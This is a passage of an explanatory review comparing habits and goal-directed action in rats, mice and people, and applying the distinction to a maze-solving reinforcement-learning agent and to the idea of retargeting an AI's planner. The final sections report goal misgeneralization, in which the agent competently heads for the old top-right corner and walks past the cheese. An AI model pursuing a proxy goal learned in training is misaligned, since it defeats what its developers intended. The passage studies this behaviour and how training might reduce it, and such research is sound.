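An action can also survive devaluation because the animal hasn't yet learned that the reward has become bad. Balleine and colleagues had 16 thirsty rats pull a chain and then press a lever (or the reverse), first for water and then, in a single session, for sugar solution. Half the rats received lithium chloride, which made them ill, straight after that session, and the other half received it six hours later, too late to devalue the sugar. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats treated straight away performed the second action, the one just before the reward, less than the other group did, but performed the first action just as much.

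A second experiment showed that rats performed the first action for the sake of the sugar, although the usual reading would call it a habit. This time every rat was ill right after the sugar session, and before the test half of them tasted the sugar again while the rest tasted water. Tasting the sugar again reduced the first action, so the value guiding it had been out of date until the rats tasted the sugar and found it unpleasant. Robert Rescorla, another learning researcher, found that actions could decrease without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues suggest that his rats' actions came closer to the food, since his rats didn't have to push open a panel to reach it.

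When the researchers in the first experiment later let the rats earn the sugar again, those that had been ill straight away soon cut back on both actions. A rewarded test would therefore have hidden the difference between the first action and the second.

### Damaging parts of the brain

If separate brain circuits support habits and goal-directed actions, damaging one circuit should leave the other kind of behaviour intact. Researchers have focused on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions, and on the prelimbic and infralimbic areas, two neighbouring parts of the frontal cortex.

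In 2004 Henry Yin and colleagues damaged the dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the structure, and found that rats kept adjusting to devaluation even after long training. Damage to the upper inner part had roughly the opposite effect, because habits appeared early. A year before, Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau had found a similar contrast in the cortex. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, review these results, which fit a simple pattern:

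| Damaged area | After short training | After long training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Adjusts to devaluation | Keeps responding |
| Dorsolateral striatum | Adjusts | Adjusts |
| Infralimbic cortex | Adjusts | Adjusts |
| Prelimbic cortex | Keeps responding | Keeps responding |

Smith and Graybiel describe a plus-shaped maze in which a rat starts from the south arm and turns right to find food in the east arm. The experimenter then starts it from the north arm. A rat that knows the food's location turns left, but a rat that has learned to turn right does so again and ends up in the west arm. Long-trained rats tend to turn right, and this response depends on the dorsolateral striatum.

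A rat whose dorsolateral striatum is permanently damaged before training might never form a habit, or it might form one but be unable to express it. Temporary inactivation can separate these possibilities. Coutureau and Killcross inactivated the infralimbic cortex after rats had formed a habit, and the rats again adjusted their behaviour to the value of the food. Dolan and Dayan report that damage to the prelimbic area impairs goal-directed behaviour if it occurs before training but not if it occurs afterwards, so this area seems to matter more for learning what an action produces than for using that knowledge later.

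Lesions are also coarse. Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, damaged the prelimbic and infralimbic areas together, which should combine two opposite effects. They then gave one rat in each pair a pellet whenever it had gone 20 seconds without pressing the lever. Its partner received pellets at the same moments, whatever it did. Healthy rats gradually pressed less in both situations. Among the 12 rats with lesions, those whose pressing prevented food also pressed less, as normal, but those whose pressing had no effect kept pressing. Sorting brain areas into "habit" and "goal" areas is too simple to explain how a single lesion could remove one kind of sensitivity to consequences and spare another.

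Bouton also reports that, in his own laboratory, inactivating the infralimbic cortex reduced a response that rats had practised for a long time but did not affect a newer one, as expected from the table. However, the devaluation test showed that both responses were goal-directed. The infralimbic cortex may therefore matter for any well-practised behaviour, habitual or not.

### Silencing an area for half a second

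Newer methods can silence a brain region at more precise times. Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018), in *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, trained mice on two levers, one with a ratio schedule and one with an interval schedule, chosen so that pressing and reward rates matched. Each mouse could then have a habit on one lever and a goal-directed action on the other. The researchers made infralimbic neurons sensitive to light and silenced them for half a second at each press. They also broke the connection between pressing and reward by delivering the sugar solution whether or not the mice pressed. Mice with a habit normally keep pressing after this change, but silencing the area at each press made them respond to it.

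The study is less convincing about devaluation. The researchers compared how much the mice pressed after filling up on sugar solution with how much they pressed when hungry. They acknowledge that the mice might have pressed less simply because they were full. Pressing on the two schedules might also have faded at different speeds once the reward stopped. The silencing result avoids the problem of fullness because it comes from the free-reward test, but it shows only that the mice became sensitive again to whether pressing worked.

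### Overtrained mice that became flexible again

*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, published in 2026, combined short and long training, two tests of flexibility and temporary silencing of the dorsolateral striatum. The researchers held each mouse's head still so that researchers could watch the same neurons under a microscope for days in later studies. Pressing the active lever produced a tone and a small amount of chocolate or vanilla Ensure, a nutritional drink, while pressing a second lever did nothing.

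At first, every press earned a reward. Once a mouse had made 50 presses in an hour on two consecutive days, which took about five days on average, it spent one day on an interval schedule averaging 15 seconds. It then spent either two days (the "limited" group) or seven days (the "overtrained" group) on an interval schedule averaging 30 seconds. The groups' training differed only in the length of this last stage.

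The devaluation test measured unrewarded pressing on two days, once after the mouse had filled up on the flavour it had earned by pressing and once after it had filled up on the other flavour. Both flavours reduce hunger, so a difference between the days reflects the earned flavour's loss of value. Among the 27 mice, those with limited training pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had earned, while overtrained mice pressed about equally on both days.

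The researchers also calculated an index,

$$\text{devaluation index} = \frac{\text{presses on devalued day}}{\text{presses on devalued day} + \text{presses on valued day}}$$

A mouse that presses 20 times on the devalued day and 60 times on the other scores 0.25, and one that presses equally on both scores 0.5. Using this index instead of raw presses can affect conclusions. A mouse that drops from 20 presses to 15 scores 0.43, while one that drops from 100 to 95 scores 0.49, although both made five fewer presses. In this study the raw counts and the index agreed. They also agreed after the first session in the lever-insertion experiment, but the effect there was statistically much stronger after the researchers adjusted for each rat's usual rate.

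In a second test, called omission, a reward arrived every 20 seconds, but any press on the active lever restarted the 20-second wait. A mouse that never pressed could collect about 180 rewards in the hour, and one that pressed every 15 seconds would get none. Mice with limited training began to press less. Overtrained mice kept pressing and received significantly fewer rewards, and they still pressed more in an unrewarded test the next day.

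To silence the dorsolateral striatum, the researchers used a virus that made neurons there produce an artificial receptor. A drug injected half an hour before each test activated the receptor and inhibited the neurons. Control mice received the same drug and a virus without the receptor, so the drug alone could not account for a difference between the groups. The area worked normally during training, so silencing it later could not have stopped the habit from forming.

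In this experiment with 39 mice, overtrained controls again pressed about equally on the two devaluation days. Overtrained mice with a silenced striatum pressed significantly less on the day their flavour had lost its value. These mice also pressed less than the overtrained controls in the omission test and collected more rewards. Silencing the striatum made little difference in mice with limited training, because they were already flexible.

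The omission results were very clear, but the devaluation results were less so. The interaction between training and silencing on the index had a p-value of 0.048, barely under the conventional 0.05 threshold. The two experiments are also not fully independent, because the first comparison included control mice from the silencing experiment. Every mouse trained on interval schedules, so the study doesn't show how long a habit would take to form on a ratio schedule, or whether one would form at all.

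### A pigeon that pecks away its dinner

Before concluding that the mice with silenced brain regions were acting for the outcome, we also have to rule out that they were drawn to signals of food. This attraction can be so strong that it makes animals miss the food itself.

Smith and Graybiel cite a classic experiment by Williams and Williams. A key on the wall lit up for a few seconds, and then a hungry pigeon received grain. If the pigeon pecked the lit key, the light went out and no grain came. The best policy was not to peck, yet the pigeons kept pecking and lost much of their food. They pecked because the light had predicted grain, even though nobody had rewarded them for pecking.

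This is not a habit in the sense of the lever experiments. Smith and Graybiel note that responses learned from signals generally don't depend on whether the action helps or hurts, but usually change when the food loses its value. A pigeon could therefore pass a devaluation test and fail an omission test without comparing the results of pecking and waiting. Balleine and colleagues use a similar attraction to explain why their rats' second action, the one nearest the sugar, became less frequent without a second taste.

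The mouse study used one working lever and one flavour per mouse, so its devaluation result has another possible explanation. A mouse full of chocolate Ensure might press less because a box that smells of chocolate no longer attracts it, rather than because it knows what the lever does. But this attraction should not have helped in the omission test, where the silenced mice also did well.

### Knowledge that doesn't control the action

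An overtrained mouse might keep pressing the lever because it has forgotten that pressing produces chocolate Ensure, or it might still know this but press out of habit. The devaluation test alone can't distinguish these explanations, because the mouse behaves the same way in both cases.

Silencing the dorsolateral striatum can show whether a mouse still knows, after long training, which flavour the lever produced. The injection taught the mouse nothing about the lever, and the mouse received no rewards during the devaluation test from which it could relearn the connection. If it pressed less after filling up on that flavour, it must have been using something it already knew. In that case, the knowledge had survived the long training, and activity in the dorsolateral striatum had kept it from controlling the press.

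If silencing made the mice sluggish, that would explain why they did better in the omission test, where pressing less earns more food, but not why they pressed more on the valued day than on the devalued one. Attraction to food signals could explain the devaluation result but not the omission result. The two explanations together could account for both results, but intact knowledge explains both on its own. Training with two levers and two foods would strengthen the case for intact knowledge, because a mouse would have to press one lever less while still pressing the other in the same box.

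A habit that overrides an animal's intact knowledge loosely resembles what could go wrong when someone retargets an AI's search. Feeding a mouse until it is full changes its whole body, whereas retargeting would change only the network's planner. The mouse experiments also removed a habit and left the planner in place, rather than giving the planner a new goal.

### New rooms and surprising food

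Bouton's laboratory restored goal-directed control without interfering with the brain, by moving rats to another box. The boxes differed in location, smell, appearance and feel. In one experiment, rats had a little lever training in box A and then a lot in box B. The researchers paired the pellets with illness in both boxes so that the aversion would not be tied to just one. In the test, pressing was a habit in B but goal-directed in A. In a further experiment, it was also goal-directed in a third box, C, where the rats had never learned to press. Rats trained only briefly remained goal-directed wherever they were tested.

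A habit can return when an animal goes back to the place where it formed. After rats had trained for a long time in place A, the researchers let them press without reward in place B until they almost stopped. When the rats returned to A, they began pressing again, and their pressing was again insensitive to the value of the pellets. Long training apparently adds a habit without erasing the earlier knowledge, and the habit is tied to the place where it formed.

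Unexpected food had a similar effect. Rats with an established habit spent one session earning sucrose instead of their usual grain pellets, or grain instead of sucrose. When the researchers then devalued the original food, these rats pressed less for it, unlike control rats whose food had not been switched. In another version, rats got a different kind of pellet in the home cage for 30 minutes just before the test. This also restored goal-directed control, although the pellets were unrelated to the lever.

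The same effect explained why the long-practised response had turned out to be goal-directed. Near the end of training on that response, the rats had also been learning the newer response in another box. When Bouton's laboratory left out this extra training, or postponed it until training on the first response was complete, the long-practised response was a habit. Giving the rats free pellets in the other box, with no response to learn, was enough to make it goal-directed again. Experimenters can easily introduce such a surprise by accident, and Bouton suggests that this may explain some failures to find habits in people.

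Two other studies support the role of context, though one complicates Bouton's account. In *Conditional deletion of neurexin-2 impaired behavioral flexibility to alterations in action–outcome contingency*, normal mice pressed on a ratio schedule in one setting and an interval schedule in another. They adjusted to devaluation in the ratio setting but not in the interval setting. *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats* describes 28 rats that repeatedly ate junk food in one box and ordinary chow in another, then learned to press levers for two new foods in a third. When tested in the junk-food box, the rats pressed habitually, even though they had learned to press elsewhere. Leaving the training box made Bouton's rats more flexible but made these rats less so, which means the effect of a move also depends on what the animal has eaten in the new place.

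## Human experiments: old responses under time pressure

Psychologists have found it surprisingly hard to produce habits in people in the laboratory. For years only one human experiment had repeated the effect of long training seen in rats. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had pressed keys for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people with one day of training cut back. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then described five failed attempts to produce habits through extra training, including two close copies of the 2009 experiment.

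| Task | People | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Experimenter disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise in one ear | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Experimenter removed one earpiece |
| Press a key for pictures of coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | Instructions said that some coins now cost points |
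| Press keys for M&Ms or Fritos | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| Press keys for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |

In every experiment, people responded less for the worthless outcome, and extra training did not reliably change this. In the shock experiment, pedal presses for the disconnected wrist fell by 74 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points for the other wrist. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training, but its most trained group was no less flexible than its least trained group. Training did make pressing feel more automatic in the popcorn experiment, where people with three days of training were more likely to say that they had pressed without having to remember to. But their pressing still depended on what the snack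 was worth.

Each group in the snack experiments had at least 24 people, compared with 15 or 16 in the original, so small samples probably don't explain why the experiments missed an effect as large as the one in 2009. De Wit and colleagues suggest that the training may have been too short, and cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days on average to form. They also suggest that healthy adults may form habits in these tasks but easily override them. In that case, the habits should show up when people have too little time to override them.

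### Answering on the beat

Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*. They taught 22 people which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols, letters of the Phoenician alphabet. After 4,000 practice trials over four days, the researchers swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. This test, called response remapping, assigns a new correct response to a familiar cue and counts returns to the old one. The same people also took the test with other symbols after minimal practice, learning the original keys only until they could answer reliably.

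When people could take their time, the four days of practice made no visible difference to how quickly they learned the swapped keys. They needed about 44 trials after the four days, compared with 40 after minimal practice.

The researchers then controlled how long people had to prepare, using what psychologists call a forced-response procedure. People heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared at a random moment up to 1.2 seconds before that tone.

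People given less than about 300 milliseconds to respond could only guess, and they pressed each key about a quarter of the time. Given roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds, people who had practiced for four days pressed the old key for a swapped symbol more often than chance. With more time, they mostly pressed the new key. After minimal practice, use of the old key did not rise in this way. In the first 300 milliseconds in which people could respond accurately, old responses were 25 percentage points more common after long practice than after minimal practice. In the next 300 milliseconds, the difference was 7 points.

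Hardwick and colleagues explain the result with a race between two responses. The old response becomes ready at time $T_A$ after the symbol appears and the new one at time $T_B$, which is usually later. Both times vary from trial to trial. Once the new response is ready it replaces the old one, and the person presses whichever key is prepared when the tone sounds. If neither is ready, the person guesses. Leaving out some smaller sources of error, the chance of an old response at time $t$ is

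$$P(\text{old}) = P(T_A<t)\,P(T_B>t) + \tfrac14\,P(T_A>t)\,P(T_B>t)$$

Suppose that after 450 milliseconds the old response is ready on 80% of trials and the new one on 30%. The old response is the only one ready on 56% of trials, and guessing adds another 3.5%, so the person presses the old key about 60% of the time. By 800 milliseconds both might be ready on nearly every trial, and the habit no longer shows in the person's responses even though it is still there.

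A second experiment gave 14 other people 20 days of practice, or 20,000 trials. Under time pressure, their old responses were 10 percentage points more common in the early window than after four days of practice. The extra practice had made the old response ready sooner but no harder to override, since people were no slower to produce the new response than after four days. In the example above, if practice makes the old response ready on 95% of trials instead of 80%, the chance of an old response rises from 60% to 67%, although the new response is as fast as before. When the researchers changed only the speed of the old response, the model they had fitted to the four-day data closely predicted the 20-day result.

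The people with 20 days of practice also made more old responses while learning the swap, even though there was no time limit. They needed about 76 trials to learn it. The researchers think they probably kept up the fast pace that had worked during practice. A person can therefore express a habit without outside time pressure, by answering too soon.

### Remapping and devaluation side by side

Hardwick and colleagues' experiment differed from the failed ones mainly by limiting preparation time and using remapping instead of devaluation. It was unclear which change had exposed the habit. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) compared remapping and devaluation using the same training and time limits.

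People played a character called Sam, who volunteered for four organisations, each shown as a coloured building. They learned whether to contact each one by phone or by bicycle. A correct choice earned points and a picture of either faces or a landscape. Training took six days and 1,440 trials. In the test, people had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare a response.

One group of 29 people took a devaluation test. The researchers told them that Sam was now bored with either faces or landscapes, and that they should not respond to the organisations that led to that outcome. A separate group of 28 took a remapping test, in which two of the organisations now wanted to be contacted the other way. They had to get more than 80% right in an untimed practice block before the test.

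The table shows how habit-like responses changed from the shortest preparation window, 0.2–0.5 seconds, in percentage points.

| Preparation time | Remapping: old responses | Devaluation: responses for the worthless outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.8 seconds | −19 | +4 |
| 0.8–1.1 seconds | −27 | +7 |
| 1.1–1.4 seconds | −28 | +6 |

The remapping results match Hardwick and colleagues' findings, but the devaluation results go in the opposite direction from what was expected. Much of the increase came from two people who did the opposite of what they were told. Without them, only the increase in the 0.8–1.1 second window was statistically significant.

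People in the devaluation group also tended not to respond when rushed, which would hide some habitual responses. In the shortest window, they did not respond on about 21% of trials even when the outcome was still valuable. Rafei and colleagues corrected for this with an index that compares responses for valuable and worthless outcomes. The index was 0.38 in the shortest window and about 0.03 to 0.06 lower in the longer ones. A similar index for remapping started at 0.50 and fell by 0.32 to 0.41. After the correction, habit-like behaviour decreased with more time in both tests, but far more in remapping.

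With only two possible responses, every error on a remapped trial is also the old response, so some of these errors must be guesses. Accuracy on the organisations that hadn't changed gives a rough idea of how many. In the shortest response window, people were right on 89% of those trials and only 64% of the remapped ones. Guessing should lower both figures, so it can't easily explain the 25-point gap, which shrank to about 8 points when people had the most time. The study had no group with minimal training, so it can't show that six days of practice caused the gap. Hardwick and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on that point.

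### Did the outcome really lose its value?

A devaluation test can only reveal a habit if the person no longer wants the outcome. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that many human experiments fail to meet this condition. Someone who is full of M&Ms may still want to win some for later, or may think the goal of the experiment is to get a high score. If they keep responding for either reason, the researcher mistakes a deliberate choice for a habit.

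The argument is a reply to two later attempts to repeat the 2009 snack experiment. Neither found an effect of training, but in both, most people failed to adjust after eating their fill, even after only one day of practice. The two teams concluded that the task created habits so effectively that one day was enough. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues thought this implausible, because a habit that reached full strength after a single session would leave people inflexible in situations they hardly knew.

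They ran a similar task with 107 students, using money instead of snacks. The students trained for one day or three, after which one of the outcomes cost money instead of earning it. Extra training again made no difference, but this time most people behaved in a goal-directed way. The researchers had predicted a single goal-directed group, but their analysis found two groups. Habit-like pressing was more common among people for whom the devaluation had worked less well and among those who had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers found the same link with weak devaluation when they reanalysed the data from the two snack experiments.

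These results undermine the claim that habits formed in a day, but they don't show that the students had no habits. Losing money gives people a better reason to suppress a habit than being full does, so a stronger devaluation could make even a real habit less visible. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues doubt that an unhurried task of this kind can measure habits in people.

People must also know which response leads to which outcome. *Kicking the habit* (2018) questioned earlier evidence for human habits, arguing that the tests had missed what people knew. Other tests consistently found that people knew about outcomes that could have guided their seemingly habitual responses. In Rafei and colleagues' experiment, people's knowledge of which organisation led to which picture fell from 93% correct on the first day to 79% before the devaluation test. The researchers corrected mistakes before the test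 began, but people who had known less still tended to distinguish less between valuable and worthless outcomes. The researchers also did not check whether people had stopped valuing the pictures that Sam was supposedly bored with.

### Which test is closer to a new target?

Remapping avoids most of these problems. People have to produce the new response reliably before the timed test, so they know it, and they want to give it because it is now correct. If they still press the old key, the experimenter can rule out a preference for the old outcome as the reason.

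The new and old responses also compete directly, as the planner and the habit do when the retargeted mouse reaches a familiar junction. A devaluation test usually measures whether someone can withhold a response, which may be a different ability from switching to a new one. Rafei and colleagues cite work by Du and Haith, who found much stronger evidence of habits after one day of training when people had to switch responses than when they had to withhold them. Du and Haith found that long practice affected withholding only for associations that people had learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2.

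Remapping still differs from retargeting because it changes which action is correct while the person's goal, to answer correctly, stays the same. Retargeting changes the agent's goal without changing what it knows about its surroundings. An experiment would match retargeting more closely if it made an old outcome worthless and required a different action to get the best remaining one.

### Correct but slower

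Luque and colleagues used a task like this in *Measuring habit formation through goal-directed response switching* (2020). Michiels, Man and colleagues describe a version of it in *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* (2026). People see a cookie and choose which of two aliens to feed. Feeding the correct alien earns 100 points, in gold or diamonds depending on the cookie, and feeding the other earns a coin worth 5. The researchers then tell people that gold, for instance, is now worth nothing. For a cookie that used to earn gold, the best choice is now the other alien, which earns 5 points.

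People mostly manage to switch, so the researchers measure how much longer a correct switch takes than the trained response did. Luque and colleagues found that this delay grew with extra training, larger rewards and time pressure. Michiels and colleagues showed 33 people some cookies 3.5 times as often as others during the first two days of training, then tested the participants in a brain scanner. The delay was again longer for the heavily trained cookies, and accuracy also dropped more for these cookies when the gold or diamonds lost their value.

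Unlike an error count, this measure can detect a habit that never produces the wrong response. But it is calculated by subtracting the time taken to give the trained response from the time taken to switch away from it, so a faster trained response also increases the result. Suppose someone takes 400 milliseconds to give a heavily trained response, 440 to give a less trained one, and 520 to switch away from either. The slowdowns are 120 and 80 milliseconds, although both switches took equally long. In Michiels and colleagues' experiment, people did respond faster to the heavily trained cookies during training, so part of the larger slowdown could come from the faster starting point. A larger slowdown is better evidence of interference when the switches also take longer.

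The different tests may not measure the same thing. Rafei and colleagues report that when another team gave the same people both kinds of test, those who made more old responses in the remapping test did not have larger reaction-time costs. So it would be unwise to treat either test as a general measure of how habitual a person is.

### A habit, or slow recall of the new rule?

People might give old responses under time pressure simply because they can't recall the new rule in time. They have had thousands of trials with the old rule and only a few dozen with the new one.

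After long practice, people in Hardwick and colleagues' experiment chose the old key more often than chance. Slow recall alone doesn't explain this, because someone who had no answer ready should have pressed each of the four keys about equally often. Replacing an older rule with a new one doesn't explain it either. In the minimal-practice condition, people also learned one set of keys and then another, and needed about as many trials to learn the second set, but their old responses never rose above chance. Something about the long practice made people recall the old key, or move to press it, first.

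The delay in giving the new response is weaker evidence of habit. After four days of practice, people took 155 milliseconds longer to prepare correct responses for swapped symbols than for unchanged ones. After minimal practice, the difference was 33 milliseconds and not statistically significant. But some of the larger gap must come from practice having made people faster at the unchanged symbols.

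Wang, Zwosta and colleagues (2024), in *The dynamics of functional brain network segregation in feedback-driven learning*, taught people a rule before training a habit that could conflict with it. In two studies, with 50 and 93 participants, people first learned which key would change the screen's background colour for each of two categories of picture. They then learned by trial and error which key to press for each individual picture to win money or avoid losing it. In the final test, no money was at stake and they had to follow the colour rule again. The rule sometimes required the key they had practised with that picture and sometimes the other one.

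The researchers fitted a model in which evidence for a response builds up until it reaches a threshold. Evidence built up about 9% more slowly in the first study, and 8% more slowly in the second, when the practised key conflicted with the colour rule than when the two agreed. People had to recall the same rule in both cases, so slow recall can't explain the difference. The practised key was still affecting responses after the money had stopped, though the comparison doesn't show whether it slowed people down when it conflicted with the rule or sped them up when it agreed.

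In a subtler version of the objection, Köster (2021) proposed in *Are Action Slips Goal-Directed after All?* that such slips come from goal-directed processes that retrieve the wrong information about what an action leads to. On this view, a rushed person who presses the old key is still trying to be correct, but relies on an outdated fact that practice has made easy to recall. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue instead that familiar cues trigger habits directly, without activating a goal. Long practice could have either effect, so the rise in old responses between 300 and 600 milliseconds fits both accounts.

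Someone retargeting an agent could fix slips of the kind Köster describes by correcting the planner's facts, but this would not fix habits that bypass the planner.

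## Behaviour of a maze-solving agent: when it goes to the cheese

The simulated mouse in the earlier examples has a real counterpart. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a series of neural networks to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these networks closely. The agent goes to the cheese in some mazes and walks past it in others, and a few distances in the maze partly predict which it will do.

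The agent has 3.5 million adjustable weights and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image by applying the same small filters at every position. At each step it receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and produces probabilities for moving in each of the four directions or staying put. It has no memory, so these probabilities depend only on the current picture, even if the mouse has just walked into a dead end and back out.

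Langosco and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.999, so cheese 30 steps away was worth 97% of its value. The cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares of the maze, and by the end of training the agent reached it in nearly every episode.

### Moving the cheese

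When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the empty top-right corner. An agent trained only with cheese exactly in the corner square ignored cheese in other places and went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to use them for something other than the training reward. It differs from a failure of capability, in which the mouse would get stuck in the new mazes rather than cross them competently to the wrong place.

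Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why ordinary training allows this. Suppose the choice between aiming for the cheese and aiming for the corner matters in only a share $\alpha$ of the training mazes, and that the mouse can earn at most 1 in any maze. A mouse that always aims for the corner then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If $\alpha$ is one in a thousand, its average score is within 0.001 of the best possible, and training that settles for a nearly optimal policy may settle for this one. They propose training on the mazes where the agent's regret is largest. Regret is

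$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

which is the gap, in maze $\theta$, between the best achievable return and the return of the agent's policy $\pi$. For a corner-seeking mouse, regret is large when the cheese is far from the corner. In their experiments, methods based on regret were more robust than ordinary training, although they sometimes still produced misgeneralization.

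With a 5×5 region, the cheese was usually not in the corner itself but was never more than a few squares away, so the mouse could head for the top right and look for the cheese when it got there. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 agents, each with a different size of region, and the two with the smallest regions (1×1 and 2×2) did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. Agents trained with larger regions were more likely to find cheese anywhere in the maze, but they still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

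### Choosing at a fork

In some mazes the cheese lies on the way to the top-right corner, so an observer can't tell which one the mouse is heading for. Mini and colleagues therefore looked for mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split. From 10,000 random mazes, they kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

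They then tried to predict the outcome with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability:

$$P(\text{reaches cheese}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b_0 + b_1 d_1 + b_2 d_2 + b_3 d_3$$

They fitted the weights $b$ on 80% of the mazes and tested the predictions on the rest, repeating this with different splits. Of the 11 measurements they tried, three had stable effects. All three are distances with negative weights, so the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when these distances were greater.

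| Distance | Accuracy with this distance alone | Accuracy with only the other two |
|---|---|---|
| $d_1$: straight line from the cheese to the top-right square | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| $d_2$: path from the decision square to the cheese | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| $d_3$: straight line from the decision square to the cheese | 76.1% | 81.7% |

Together, the three distances gave 82.4% accuracy. Always guessing that the mouse reaches the cheese gives 71.4%, so the distances remove more than a third of the errors. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the agent samples its moves from a probability distribution, so the same maze can turn out either way.

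The distance from the cheese to the corner was the most useful predictor of whether the mouse would go to the cheese. In one example maze, the mouse goes four squares out of its way for cheese near the top right, but in another it passes up cheese only two squares away near the mouse's starting point. The distance from the decision square to the corner did not help on its own. How close the cheese was to its old location seems to have mattered more than how far the mouse still had to travel to the corner.

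Path length affects whether the mouse chooses to go toward the cheese. In a follow-up analysis, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, and the probability of the first move toward the cheese reliably fell. Accumulated errors alone would not explain this drop, though they could make the mouse reach distant cheese less often even if path length had no effect on its choices. A mouse that makes the right move 99% of the time gets through 10 steps without an error 90% of the time, but through 40 steps only 67% of the time.

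### Near in a straight line or near on foot

The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese matters most in judging whether the mouse acts from habit, because the mouse can't walk through walls. Suppose the cheese is 12 steps away in two mazes, but in one it is behind a wall, three squares away in a straight line, and in the other it is at the end of a straight corridor. An agent that calculated the discounted reward would get $10 \times 0.999^{12}$, or about 9.9, in both mazes and would treat them alike. If the mouse goes for the cheese behind the wall more often, it is responding to the straight-line distance. Training could easily produce this response, since most of the rewarded moves toward cheese were made when it was a few squares away.

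Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness activates the pursuit of cheese, but the evidence is weak. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so few mazes help a regression separate their effects. This correlation roughly doubles the standard error of each weight. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about 37 mazes in 5,239. When Grietzer repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it out did not lower accuracy.

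Results were similar for other agents from the same series. Mini and colleagues ran the regression on 13 of the 15 agents, using about 550 mazes for each. The weights for path length and for the distance from cheese to corner were negative in all 13. The weight for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was zero in three agents and positive in one. Mazes that differ only in this distance are also hard to make by hand, and the few the team tried gave mixed results.

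Grietzer and Turner therefore rated the evidence for this factor as weak and the evidence for the other two as strong. The team's first analysis had also included a fourth factor, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right 5×5 region. Its weight had an unexpected sign, as if the mouse were more likely to go to the cheese when the decision square was farther from that region, and the follow-up dropped it as a statistical artefact. The argument for a cue-triggered pull depends on the factor with weak evidence, and dropping the fourth factor does not affect it.

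The distance from the cheese to the corner can support part of the argument instead. It is also a straight-line distance, and a mouse that simply compared the discounted values of cheese and corner would ignore it, because cheese 12 steps away is worth 9.9 wherever it lies. The effect of this distance makes sense if the mouse is drawn more strongly to cheese near the corner, where going to the cheese used to earn reward.

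But Grietzer and Turner point out that a single fixed scoring rule might produce the same effect. Suppose the mouse gains a little on every turn for being near the top-right corner, gains a bonus for landing on the cheese, discounts the future, and ignores that the cheese ends the episode. It would then lose more by going to cheese far from the corner, because it would spend many turns in lower-scoring places. They doubted that a rule like this would predict the agent's choices in detail, but they did not test it. If it did, the strong effects would be evidence of an odd goal and could be explained without a cue-triggered response.

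### Cheese in an empty maze

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* tested the same agent in 15×15 mazes with no walls, mapping the direction it favoured on every square with and without cheese. Without cheese, the agent tended toward the top right only near the edges and corners, and its moves in the middle of the maze had no clear direction. Cheese in the top-right corner drew the agent decisively toward it, but not from everywhere in the maze. Cheese in the other corners or near the centre also changed the agent's direction on nearby squares, but made little difference farther away.

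To test whether the network failed to detect distant cheese, the study trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. The probes predicted whether the maze contained cheese, for every combination of mouse and cheese positions. They were perfect in most layers and 90% accurate at the layer that produces the move probabilities, compared with 50% for guessing. The study also measured how much the cheese changed the activations as the mouse moved away from it along the diagonal. In the later layers, the change was largest when the mouse was next to the cheese and had mostly faded by about four squares away.

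So information about the cheese is present throughout the network, but it noticeably changes behaviour only when the mouse is near the cheese. Because the cheese is visible in the input picture, a probe can detect a trace of it that later layers barely use. The 90% accuracy at the output also suggests that distant cheese slightly alters the move probabilities, but too little to show up in a map of the mouse's directions.

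The agent loosely resembles the overtrained mice that kept pressing the lever out of habit even though they seemed to know what it produced. But what those mice knew was the result of an action. The probes detect only that cheese is present, which is no evidence that the network represents what would happen if the agent reached it.

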